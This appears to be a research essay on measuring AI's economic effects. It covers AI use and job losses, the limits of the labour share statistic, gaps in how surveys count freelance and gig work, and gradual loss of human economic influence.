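No published study appears to show that AI use, measured first, predicts later job losses. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) comes closest, covering 364 white-collar occupations. Between 2022 and 2025, employment growth was 2.6 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more Claude use. But the conversations used to measure this date from December 2024 onwards, after most of that period had passed. Job losses could therefore have affected use, for example if the remaining staff turned to Claude to cover for colleagues who had left. When Gan also accounted for the 2023 feasibility ratings, the link with use weakened to 1.8 points and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The logs therefore added little to the ratings.

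*Canaries in the Coal Mine* finds that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate, which suggests that the automation label may be somewhat informative despite its faults. However, the paper has a similar timing problem, because the decline began after late 2022, before the usage data used to sort the occupations were collected.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. This result compares their measure with another forecast, not with actual job losses, and they found no clear effect when they tested for one on unemployment. When Yin and Ogut adjusted for the workforce, the link with the forecasts shrank by almost half.

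A single firm can observe its AI use and hiring together. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that junior roles had become a smaller share of technical hiring. These changes happened over the same period, but again that does not show that one predicts the other. Anthropic builds the models, so its experience may not be typical of a retailer or a publisher. But comparing AI use with hiring and payments to freelancers at a few hundred ordinary firms would be far more informative than national averages for occupations.

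Researchers could already run a simpler test. They could rank tasks by automated use in the data that Anthropic released in early 2025, then check whether freelance job posts for the highest-ranked tasks fell faster than posts for other tasks over the following eighteen months. They would also need to show that the logs predicted the losses better than the 2023 ratings did.

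## The case that job counts measure the wrong thing

People can keep their jobs, and even grow richer, while employers and governments come to need them less. Even if AI use predicted job losses perfectly, researchers tracking it could therefore miss much of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Surveys, payment data, tax forms and usage logs can all help researchers find out who has lost work, but if the main danger is that people are needed less, counting freelancers properly would not reveal it.

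### Richer but less influential

Relative disempowerment would probably look like an economic boom. AI would raise output, and people would share in the gains through investments, government payments or a universal basic income, even as labour's share of national income fell towards zero. AI systems would make more of the economic decisions, and a growing part of output would go into things that serve no human purpose, such as computing infrastructure.

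Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. In an economy of 100 units, households therefore direct the use of 70. If the economy grows tenfold and households spend 210, they are three times as rich, but their choices direct only 21 percent of output. Firms would have much less reason to compete for their custom, even though income statistics would show a large improvement.

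The richer households could still end up poor in some respects. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so a family whose income had tripled could struggle to heat its home if energy prices rose fivefold.

Wages may also give false reassurance until quite late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

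### Has anyone measured the proposed indicators?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking three measures: AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. As of late 2026, nobody appears to publish a regular series for any of them. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather such indicators in one place, but it can't do so until someone produces the data.

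AI's share of GDP is hard even to define. National accounts assign income to whoever receives it, so the value of a chatbot's work ends up in the AI company's revenue and its customers' profits. Counting only what customers pay would understate AI's role, because AI is cheap. On Stevens's lowest estimate, a firm that replaces $100 of freelance writing spends an extra $3 on AI. Only that $3 would count towards AI's share, although AI now does work that used to cost $100. Brookings' *Counting AI* offers a blueprint for including AI investment and use in the US national accounts, where intangible capital is already hard to measure. That would be useful, but investment figures would not show how far firms defer to the AI they buy.

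In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted metrics exist for decision-making. They propose measuring which groups can settle a decision, how small those groups can be, and who is in them. A group is a minimal coalition if it can settle the decision but could no longer do so if any one member left.

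Suppose a bank's loan committee has three members, and any two can approve a loan. The bank then gives an AI system a vote, and two votes are still enough. One person and the AI can now approve a loan over the objections of the other two. All three people keep their jobs and salaries, but the number of people needed to approve a loan has fallen from two to one. The bank could also let the AI choose which applications reach the committee, which would give it influence even without a vote. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose power.

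This would be much harder to apply to a real company, where a manager may formally approve every recommendation an AI makes. The manager might be checking carefully and agreeing, or might have stopped reading them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop evaluations for such cases, because existing tests of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not AI's effect on who makes decisions.

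Some spending by AI agents leaves a public record, but these records don't reliably show how much agents spend. In x402, a payment system designed for software, a program that requests data is asked to pay. It signs a transfer of digital currency, which an intermediary checks and records on a blockchain. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied records of hundreds of millions of these payments and concluded that the total cannot be used to measure adoption. The intermediary covers the transaction fees, so anyone who wants the system to look popular can generate payments almost for free. The blockchain also doesn't show who controls a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that x402 payments look the same there as other transfers of the same type, so a count gives only an upper limit.

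Ordinary shopping has the opposite problem, because AI can influence a purchase without paying for anything. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who asks an AI agent to compare products, discovers a new retailer, and then completes the purchase elsewhere. The payment record would still show a person buying something.

### Wages, quits and strikes

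Without direct measures, researchers could look for lost leverage in what workers manage to get from employers. Economists often model pay as the result of a bargain:

$$w = b + \beta\,(p - a - b)$$

Here $w$ is the worker's pay, $p$ is the value of what she produces, and $b$ is what she could earn elsewhere. $a$ is what the employer would gain by using AI instead of her, and $\beta$ is her share of the gain from working together.

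Suppose a translator produces $80,000 of value a year for a publisher, could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and gets half of what the two gain by working together. With no AI alternative, her pay is $60,000. If AI could give the publisher $20,000 of value a year without her, her pay falls to $50,000 the next time they negotiate, although she keeps her job and works as hard as before. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) similarly argues that generative AI weakens workers' bargaining power by adding to the supply of skilled work, while investors, who live on capital, are largely unaffected.

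But suppose AI also makes the translator more productive, raising her output to $100,000. Her pay is then $60,000 again, even though her share of what she produces has fallen from 75 to 60 percent. A measure of leverage therefore has to compare pay with output.

Quits give some information about $b$, since people leave their jobs more readily when they can find better ones. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the economic adviser Gene Sperling, who writes that "tighter job markets give workers options". It also reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if pre-pandemic growth had continued, mostly because firms have hired less. Slow hiring can weaken the position even of people who keep their jobs, because they have fewer offers to take to their employer. The researchers who made the estimate caution that high interest rates and the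 end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, and a fall in quits would be just as hard to attribute to AI.

Strike counts are harder still to interpret. Workers may strike rarely because they have no leverage, or because they have so much that employers settle early. The effects of a strike would be more informative. If a call centre's staff walked out and AI answered 90 percent of the calls, both sides would learn how much the staff's leverage had shrunk. But workers who suspect that their leverage has shrunk will probably not strike, so the clearest evidence would be missing where the loss was greatest. Official figures on quits and strikes also cover only employees, so they leave out a freelancer who turns down a badly paid project.

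### Labour's part of the tax base

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI output, argues that governments would lose their incentive to look after citizens if they drew most of their revenue from AI capital. It compares such governments to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from their citizens' labour, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples.

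The paper's claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is too strong, because Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the state is run, so these two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Kulveit and colleagues make the narrower claim that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with their own income can use it to keep elites and the military loyal.

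The share of public revenue that comes from taxing pay could therefore serve as an indicator, and governments already publish most of the necessary figures. However, an ordinary income tax also covers investment income. If AI companies' shares rose sharply and people sold them at a profit, income tax receipts would rise, and the state could seem to depend more on its citizens when it depended more on AI. The indicator would also move whenever a government changed its tax rates, so researchers would have to separate the effects of those changes from changes in where income comes from.

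### The labour share

Kulveit and colleagues call the labour share a traditional measure and want others used alongside it, but it is the only one of their economic indicators with a long official record. The main US series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers nonfarm business, which is about three quarters of the economy. It leaves out government and nonprofit organisations because statisticians measure the output of these organisations largely by their staff pay.

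According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Workers were getting slightly richer while their share was at a record low. Relative disempowerment would produce this pattern, but so could many other things.

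To calculate the share, the Bureau needs to know how much people earn from work. For employees this is simple. A self-employed person's income is harder, because it mixes pay for work with a return on equipment and other capital. A photographer who clears $50,000 a year may owe some of that to her cameras and studio. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes* confirm that it deals with this by assuming that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used the same assumption in its international comparisons. The formula is:

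$$\text{labour share} = \frac{C_E + \frac{C_E}{H_E} \times H_S}{Y}$$

Here $C_E$ is employees' total pay and benefits, $H_E$ is the hours they work, $H_S$ is the hours that self-employed people work, and $Y$ is output. What self-employed people actually earn does not appear anywhere in the formula. (The rule applies to unincorporated businesses. If a freelancer incorporates, the statistics treat her as her own company's employee.)

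In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, employees earn 54 for 90 hours of work. That is 0.6 an hour, so the formula assigns self-employed people 6 for their 10 hours. If they do earn 6, all of it for work, the formula's labour share of 60 percent is correct. The table shows what happens if AI then halves the self-employed people's income in different ways.

| | At the start | Rates halve, clients keep the savings | Rates halve, clients cut their prices | Hours halve, clients keep the savings |
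|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Actual self-employed pay | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assigned self-employed pay | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Official labour share | 60% | 60% | 61.9% | 57% |
| True labour share | 60% | 57% | 58.8% | 57% |

If freelancers work the same hours for half the money, the official share stays at 60 percent while the true share falls to 57. If clients pass the savings on to their customers, the official share rises, because output falls in money terms while the pay the formula assigns to freelancers does not. The formula detects lost hours but misses the rate cuts that often come first.

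The hours figures come from the household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *An improved estimate of self-employment hours* describes efforts to make these figures less volatile. Better hours data would help with the last column of the table but not with the two before it.

The assumption has produced odd results before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* reports that in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the formula assigned self-employed people more pay than their entire income, which implies that their capital income was negative.

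Other methods could reduce the problem. Giandrea and Stewart, whose work the article describes, tried giving self-employed people the average pay of corporate employees in the same occupation. This changed the labour share by an average of only 0.27 percentage points between 1979 and 2013, and it would still miss a fall in freelance rates if employees' pay held up. *Measuring Wages of Self-Employed Workers* (Jang, 2024) instead estimates self-employed people's hourly pay directly, by comparing those who own a business with those who do not. The Bureau also has a second, annual series that scales its estimates to match self-employed people's actual income, so it should detect a collapse in freelance rates. But as of 2017 this series appeared about 16 months after the end of the year it described.

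Even a perfectly measured labour share would detect early losses among freelancers poorly. The 200,000 illustrators in the earlier example together lost $4 billion a year. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York's analysis for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, puts gross domestic income at about $32.2 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The illustrators' loss would lower the labour share of that income by about 0.01 percentage points. The imputation becomes a serious problem only if AI reduces pay for self-employed people in general, whose income makes up 6.7 percent of the total.

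A simpler measure leaves out self-employed people. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. This avoids the imputation, but in the invented economy it would stay at 54 percent even if freelancers' rates halved or they lost all their work.

### Why the labour share has fallen

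The same imputation can make the labour share fall when nothing has happened to workers. If a self-employed consultant's rates rise faster than employees' pay, the imputation counts the extra income as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that it now treats about half of self-employed people's income as capital income, up from less than a fifth in 1990. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the measured decline in the labour share to the imputation in a 2013 study that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites.

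The rest of the decline has causes that long predate chatbots. The Bureau's series first dropped below 60 percent in 2005, reached 56.0 percent at the end of 2011, and then partly recovered. One study of more than 50 countries attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Elsby and his co-authors also blamed the offshoring of labour-intensive production. The labour share also tends to fall by about 1.3 points in the first three quarters after a recession, when output recovers before pay does. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe the US labour share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century. They use a different dataset, and the disagreement shows how much the measured trend depends on how the labour share is defined.

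DiSalvo and York object to the headline figure for another reason. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents goes to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits. Nobody receives this money as wages or profit, yet people often count it as capital's share. A tariff, for example, automatically lowers the labour share. After removing depreciation and these taxes, DiSalvo and York find that employees' share of net income rose from about 69 percent in the late 1940s to 75 percent in the 1970s and has since fallen to 68.3 percent, which they call a "round trip".

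They are right about tariffs, but labour's share returns to its earlier level only if self-employed people are left out. Their income was about 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s and is 9.1 percent now. DiSalvo and York say this income is probably mostly pay for work. If all of it is counted as labour income, labour's share fell from about 87 percent to 77 percent, while the remainder, which clearly belongs to capital, rose from about 13 percent to 22.6 percent. The largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools, so this is not evidence of an AI effect either.

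Removing depreciation could also hide the change that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Suppose that of every 100 units of output, workers receive 60, owners receive 20, and 20 go to replacing worn-out machines. Labour's net share is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. Later, data centres full of short-lived chips raise replacement costs to 40, leaving 45 for workers and 15 for owners. Labour's net share is still 75 percent, but its gross share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. The net share is better for judging how workers and owners divide what they can consume, but the gross share, despite its faults, is probably better for judging how much of the economy runs on human work.

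### Ownership, votes and redistribution

A falling labour share would matter less if people kept their influence in other ways. They could own the companies that profit from AI, for example through pension funds. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning capital is not enough to keep influence if it is the wrong kind of capital. But a broad share fund, unlike the landowners' fields, would give people a stake in whichever companies succeeded. The bigger weakness of relying on ownership may be that many people own few or no shares.

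Votes are a stronger protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper that proposes a new legal entity for AI agents, argues that someone must receive the returns from automation, and that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Governments could redistribute the money, perhaps mainly to people who lost their jobs.

Governments already redistribute on a large scale when voters want it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) compares three countries using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In 2019, the coefficient before taxes and benefits was 0.505 in the United States, 0.508 in the United Kingdom and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Market incomes were almost equally unequal in the three countries, so most of the difference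 in final inequality came from political decisions about taxes and benefits.

But all three states still needed their workers in 2019, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if they didn't. *Crisis without Collapse* gives a theoretical reason for concern. In its model, an elite chooses how much to redistribute, and gives everyone else just enough to make revolt not worth the risk. The threat of revolt comes and goes, so people have no reason to trust promises the elite makes under pressure. Voting rights and constitutional social rights solve this by making the promises hard to withdraw. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments tended to extend the vote when the risk of revolution was high.

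If AI surveillance and policing made revolt hopeless, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, the elite in this model would have no reason to offer anything new. Whether people kept what they already had would depend on whether institutions can outlast the threat of revolt that created them. Norway is encouraging because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about redistribution itself. They say that once people live on state payments, the state has economic leverage over them, whereas previously it needed their taxes. Higher benefits could therefore keep incomes stable while people's influence shrank, and income statistics would again not show the loss.

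### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the mechanism of gradual loss. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, it can fail even if its finances were sound. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could lead to protest, regulation or serious conflict long before the loss was complete.

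Jedlička is right to question how smoothly the scenario unfolds, though he overstates the point somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that lobbying and competition could defeat such efforts. But neither they nor Jedlička, who offers historical analogies, estimate how strong the resistance would be.

Jedlička's objection is strongest when the harm is visible. If millions of people lost their jobs in a few years, they would very likely organise, and politicians would want their votes. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people whose incomes are rising have little reason to protest about a shrinking share of influence that nobody measures.

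## How much work the surveys miss, and whether the gap could hide a decline

Job counts are a poor measure of influence, but they could still reveal losses among freelancers if they recorded freelance work consistently. The household survey certainly misses some of this work. The size of that gap limits how large a loss could go unseen. If the gap changes over time, the survey gets the trend wrong as well as the level.

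### Asking the official questions again

Bracha and Burke (2023), in *Informal Work and Official Employment Statistics*, tested the household survey's employment questions on about 1,000 heads of household every December from 2015 to 2022. They also listed activities such as babysitting, ride-hailing and paid online tasks, and asked people whether they were currently doing any, for how many hours a month and for how much money. Bracha and Burke call all of this informal work, whether or not it is taxed, so "gig work" is a less confusing name here. On average, 26 percent of respondents did some gig work, and 15 percent did gig work other than selling things or renting them out.

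Most of these people already counted as employed. To find missed workers, Bracha and Burke looked for people who had done gig work in the previous 14 days but counted as unemployed or outside the labour force under the official questions. Counting them as employed would have raised the employment rate by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the year. That is more than the steepest annual fall in employment during the Great Recession.

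The sample makes this figure doubtful. About 65 percent of respondents also answered surveys for pay, and the question about the previous 14 days did not exclude this. A retired person whose only recent paid activity was filling in questionnaires could therefore count as a missed worker. When Bracha and Burke stopped reclassifying anyone who took paid surveys, the increase shrank to between 0.25 and 1.1 points, or roughly 600,000 to 2.6 million adults. They treat this as a lower bound, because many survey takers do other gig work too. Abraham and Amaya (2019) had also estimated a gap of 3 to 5 points, but their respondents did small online tasks for pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were not typical either.

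The missing hours are few even on the generous definition. Counting unrecorded gig work, including side work that employed people did not mention, would have added 1.4 percent to household heads' total hours in 2019 and 1.1 percent in 2021. More than half of the missed workers were 60 or over, and more than 40 percent described themselves as retired. The missed workers were also more likely than other gig workers to call the work a hobby.

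Employed people who leave out their side work are more relevant to AI. In 2019 and 2021, the official questions missed about a fifth of the gig hours that employed people worked. The people who left these hours out were younger and richer than those who reported theirs, and more likely to have a degree and to work online. The teacher who writes through Upwork in the evenings fits this description well. However, Bracha and Burke left professional freelance work out of their main measure and added it only as a check. Including it raised participation moderately but did not change its trend.

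### The Bureau's defence of its questions

The main official question is whether a person did "ANY work for pay" in the previous week, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics thinks is broad enough to cover gigs. Allard and Polivka (2018), in *Measuring labor market activity today*, tested this for the Bureau with the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did the previous day. The interviewer then asks which activities were part of a job, and which others the person expected to be paid for. Someone who photographed a wedding for money but did not think of it as a job should mention it in answer to the last question.

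Only 0.9 percent of the population did any such activity on an average day between 2012 and 2016, while 42 percent worked. Some of these activities, such as holding a yard sale, were not really work. About 657,000 people a day who were counted as not employed did something closer to work, such as babysitting or playing in a band for pay.

The number of workers missed over a whole week depends on how often each person does this work. The official questions would miss 657,000 workers if the same people did it every day, and seven times as many, or 4.6 million, if each person did it on only one day a week. These figures are 0.3 and 1.8 percent of the population aged 15 or over, a range that overlaps with Bracha and Burke's lower estimates. A gap of about 1 percent of adults, or perhaps 2, would fit both studies.

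The test cannot detect every kind of missed work. One person usually answers the household survey for everyone at the address, but people in the time-use survey answer only for themselves. The test would therefore miss side work that a parent or spouse forgets to mention. Someone hiding cash income would probably hide it from both surveys. Allard and Polivka also acknowledge that the Bureau had not tested how gig workers understand the words "work" and "job".

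### Contractors recorded as employees

The household survey records some contractors as employees, and this error may be large. According to Bracha and Burke, when Abraham and colleagues (2023) corrected for it, the estimated share of workers who were independent contractors in their main job nearly doubled. The correction comes from a single year's survey, so it can't show whether the error is growing.

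The error makes a loss of freelance income harder to find. Beech points out that the survey's quarterly earnings data do not separate employees from independent contractors. If a contractor is listed as an employee, her pay is averaged with that of actual employees. A collapse in freelance rates could then look like slightly slower wage growth for employees.

### Why estimates run from 1 to 38 percent

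A nurse designs two wedding invitations through Fiverr in March and does no other freelance work that year. In July, a survey of main jobs will count her only as a nurse. A survey covering any platform work in the previous week or month will also miss the invitations, but one covering the past year will count her as a freelancer. All of these results are correct, and such differences in what surveys cover explain much of the disagreement over how many Americans do gig work.

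*Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* reports that, in the Entrepreneurship in the Population Survey, about 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work as their main job in the past week, but 4.4 percent had done some in the past six months. The highest estimate comes from O'Bannon (2026), who reports in *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* that 64 million Americans do freelance work. The official count of people who are independent contractors in their main job is 11.9 million, so most of the 64 million must freelance on the side or only occasionally.

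| Source | Work counted | Which job | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, May 2017 | Platform work | Any | One week | 1.0% of workers |
| *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* | Platform work | Main | One week | 1.6% of adults |
| *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* | Platform work | Any | Six months | 4.4% of adults |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) | Independent contracting | Main | One week | 7.4% of workers |
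| Bracha and Burke | Gig work, without selling and renting | Any | "Currently" | 15% of household heads |
| Bracha and Burke | Gig work, with selling and renting | Any | "Currently" | 26% of household heads |

The denominators also differ. If about 60 percent of adults work, 1.6 percent of adults is the same number of people as 2.7 percent of workers.

*The Changing Nature of Work*, an overview of a volume of research on work arrangements, describes Polivka's argument that the right definition depends on how the number will be used. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would want to separate online work from driving and delivery, leave out people who mainly sell goods or rent out property, and record hours worked.

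### The Contingent Work Supplement

The Bureau's main source on freelancers is the Contingent Work Supplement, a set of questions it occasionally adds to the household survey. It asks about jobs that people expect to be temporary, and about arrangements such as independent contracting, on-call work and agency work. The Bureau ran it five times between 1995 and 2005, then stopped for twelve years. GAO's *Contingent Workforce* notes that several companies that rely on app-based workers started during this break. The supplement returned in May 2017, July 2023, May 2025 and July 2026.

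The share of workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as independent contractors has changed little since 1995. It was 6.7 percent in 1995, 7.4 percent in 2005, 6.9 percent in 2017 and 7.4 percent in 2023. The lowest figure in any round of the survey was 6.3 percent.

During the break, many people believed that freelancing was growing quickly. The economists Katz and Krueger ran their own version of the supplement in 2015. Their results suggested that the share of workers in all alternative arrangements had risen from 10.1 percent in 2005 to 15.8 percent, according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. In the 2017 supplement, the share was about 10 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey* says that the 2015 survey had a much smaller sample and left out some of the questions needed for a proper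 comparison. A researcher looking for AI's effect could likewise compare an old official figure with a new private one and wrongly conclude that freelancing had collapsed.

Platform work has been harder to measure. The Bureau added four questions about it in 2017, but *BLS Data on Platform Work Reflects Challenges of Measurement* (Fitzpayne and Steward, 2018) reports that they "did not work as intended". Many people said they had found work through a platform when they had not. The Bureau corrected the answers by hand to get its estimate of 1.0 percent, or 1.6 million people. It asked about platform work again in 2023 but left the answers out of the main results, which it published sixteen months later.

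The Bureau of Labor Statistics rewrote the platform section for July 2026. The old version asked separately about a person's main job and second job in a single week. The new version, described in the Bureau's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026), covers any work found through an app or website in the past four weeks. It also includes people who are not employed, and asks what kind of work respondents did and how many days and hours they typically spent on it.

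Asking about app-based work over the past four weeks, rather than one, should help the survey find more of it. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes the Bureau's test of the questions on 472 members of an online panel. Of the 243 who had done app-based work in the past four weeks, 30 had done none in the past week, so a one-week question would have missed about one in eight. The true proportion could be higher, because the researchers recruited gig workers, most of whom worked through apps every week. But about half said their daily hours varied and could not give a typical number. The survey asks such people only whether they usually work four or more hours a day, so it could miss a fall from eight hours to five.

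The new section would also fail to measure the teacher's lost income. It can record that she writes for clients online and roughly how many hours she spends on it, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* shows that the earnings questions cover only main jobs. The 2026 platform figures will not be comparable with earlier ones, but the independent contractor series can continue because its questions barely changed.

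No results from the 2025 or 2026 rounds appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS release calendar* (2026), last updated in February, listed none for the year. The latest official count of independent contractors therefore dates from July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release.

### When a gap can hide a decline

If $E$ is the official employment rate and $G$ is the share of adults whose work it misses, the true rate is $E + G$, and it changes by:

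$$\Delta E_{\text{true}} = \Delta E + \Delta G$$

If the gap stays at 1 percent of adults, $\Delta G$ is zero and the official employment rate changes by the same amount as the true rate. The gap hides a fall in employment only if it shrinks, which happens when people whose work was never recorded lose that work.

The hidden loss can't be larger than the amount of work the surveys miss. If the survey misses 1 percent of adults and AI eliminates all their work, the true employment rate falls by 1 point while the official rate stays the same. Judging by Bracha and Burke's figures, all unrecorded gig work comes to little more than 1 percent of working hours. The gap therefore can't hide a national collapse in employment, but it could easily hide an early loss of online side work, because there is so little of that work.

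The ceiling applies only to work that the survey fails to record. Cuts in freelance rates do not affect $G$, so the Bureau could count every freelancer and still miss the cuts. To detect them, it would have to ask freelancers regularly what they earn.

### Laid-off employees who turn to gigs

Official employment can also stay high because people who lose good jobs take up gig work. If employers lay off 500,000 people and 300,000 of them start delivering food, the household survey records a fall in employment of only 200,000. That count is correct, since the couriers are working, but someone who uses the employment rate to measure how much employers need people would underestimate how far that need had fallen.

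Some evidence suggests that this happens. Bracha and Burke found that online gig work rose sharply in 2020 even as gig work overall declined, and tax records show platform work tripling between 2019 and 2023, nearly all of it in transport and delivery. But Allard and Polivka note that the share of workers recorded as self-employed had drifted down over two decades, and that the share with more than one job had been fairly constant. The fall in recorded self-employment is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because a laid-off clerk who says she now works "for" a delivery company may be recorded as its employee.

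Comparing the two monthly surveys would avoid that problem. The payroll survey leaves out most contractors, so in the example it would show the full loss of 500,000 jobs. A gap of 300,000 between the surveys is too small to distinguish from chance in a single month, but it might show up in annual averages if it lasted.

The supplement offers another test by asking contractors whether they would rather have an ordinary job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in July 2023, 8.3 percent said they would, while 80.3 percent preferred to be contractors. If layoffs were pushing large numbers of people into contracting, the share who want an ordinary job should rise. That share is a better sign of distress than the number of contractors, which also grows when people choose to work for themselves. However, it covers only people who contract as their main job, and some who prefer contracting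 may have come to prefer it after failing to find anything else.

### Has the gap been stable?

The evidence suggests that the gap was roughly constant until 2022 and distorted trends little. Bracha and Burke found no systematic trend in the amount of work missed, and gig work remained a fairly stable share of total hours. Their corrected employment rate fell by about as much in 2020 as the official one. In the time-use survey, about 1 percent of people did paid activities outside a job on a given day in both 2003–07 and 2012–16, although smartphones and ride-hailing spread between the two periods.

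This evidence is too imprecise to rule out changes that would matter. With about 1,000 respondents a year and a gap of around 4 percent, two years' estimates have to differ by roughly 1.7 points, or about 4 million adults, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Bracha and Burke's higher estimate of the gap fell from 5.4 points in 2017 to a little over 3 in 2021 and 2022, partly because fewer people were doing gig work. If that fall was real, a large amount of casual work disappeared without affecting the official employment rate. But the fall could also be noise, or the result of a change in how many respondents took paid surveys. It also began well before generative AI could have caused it.

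The pandemic is also a poor guide to the effects of AI. Lockdowns hit restaurants, offices and babysitters at the same time, so recorded and unrecorded work fell together and the gap barely affected the trend. If AI replaces online side work first and leaves most salaried jobs unaffected for several years, unrecorded work would shrink while recorded work held up. The surveys could then miss that loss, even though the gap was stable in 2020.

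Bracha and Burke's last survey was in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their results cannot show whether AI has changed the gap since. Repeating the survey would be fairly cheap, though it would need a much larger sample and a question about professional freelance work.

The Bureau already has newer answers from contractors in the 2025 and 2026 supplements. Arts, design and media occupations would be a good place to start, because 28.1 percent of the people working in them in July 2023 were independent contractors. That share could stay the same even if freelancers and staff were both losing work, because laid-off staff designers could replace freelancers who gave up. The number of contractors, their hours and the proportion who want an ordinary job would together show far more than the share alone.

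## Informal and cross-border work in poorer countries

American statisticians can compare new figures on contractors with figures from 1995, but many poorer countries have only recently begun to count online work, and most of their workers have informal jobs. Early losses from AI could therefore occur where statistics are weakest, although AI can do only a small part of the work in these countries.

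### Counting informal work

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) expects about 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026 (UN News, 2026). The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8 percent of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2024, slightly more than in 2015. The ILO defines a job as informal if it lacks basic social or legal protection and employment benefits, and it excludes illegal activities (Our World in Data, *Share of workers in informal employment*, 2026).

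Countries are moving to a newer definition of employment that excludes people who farm mainly to feed their own families. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 workers are informal, and 20 of those 60 are subsistence farmers. The informal share is 60 percent under the older definition and 50 percent (40 out of 80) under the newer one, although nobody's work has changed.

Two recent international standards should make freelancers easier to identify. In 2018, the International Conference of Labour Statisticians created a category for dependent contractors, who have a commercial contract instead of an employment contract but rely on another business to organise their work, set their prices or give them access to customers. A driver whose app sets the fares is a typical example, while a designer who finds her own clients and sets her own rates is still an independent worker. In 2023, the conference adopted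 standards for the informal economy, under which dependent contractors are informal if they are unregistered or if registration gives them no effective protection.

The new categories would help separate a courier from a street vendor, both of whom older surveys might have recorded as self-employed. But identifying a dependent contractor takes several extra survey questions, and countries had little experience with these when the category was new. Neither standard by itself shows whether someone works online or has clients abroad.

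### Surveys in the Philippines and Pakistan

The Philippines and Pakistan both have many online freelancers, but they survey their workers on very different schedules.

| | Philippines | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force survey | Monthly | 2020–21, then 2024–25 |
| Households | 11,149 in August 2024 | 53,974 in 2024–25 |
| Questions on platform work | Added in May and June 2021 and in March 2025 | Added in 2024–25 |
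| Period the questions cover | Two years, in the 2025 version | Seven days |
| Platform or gig workers | 1.7 million in 2021, about 4.1 million in 2025 | 2.39 million |

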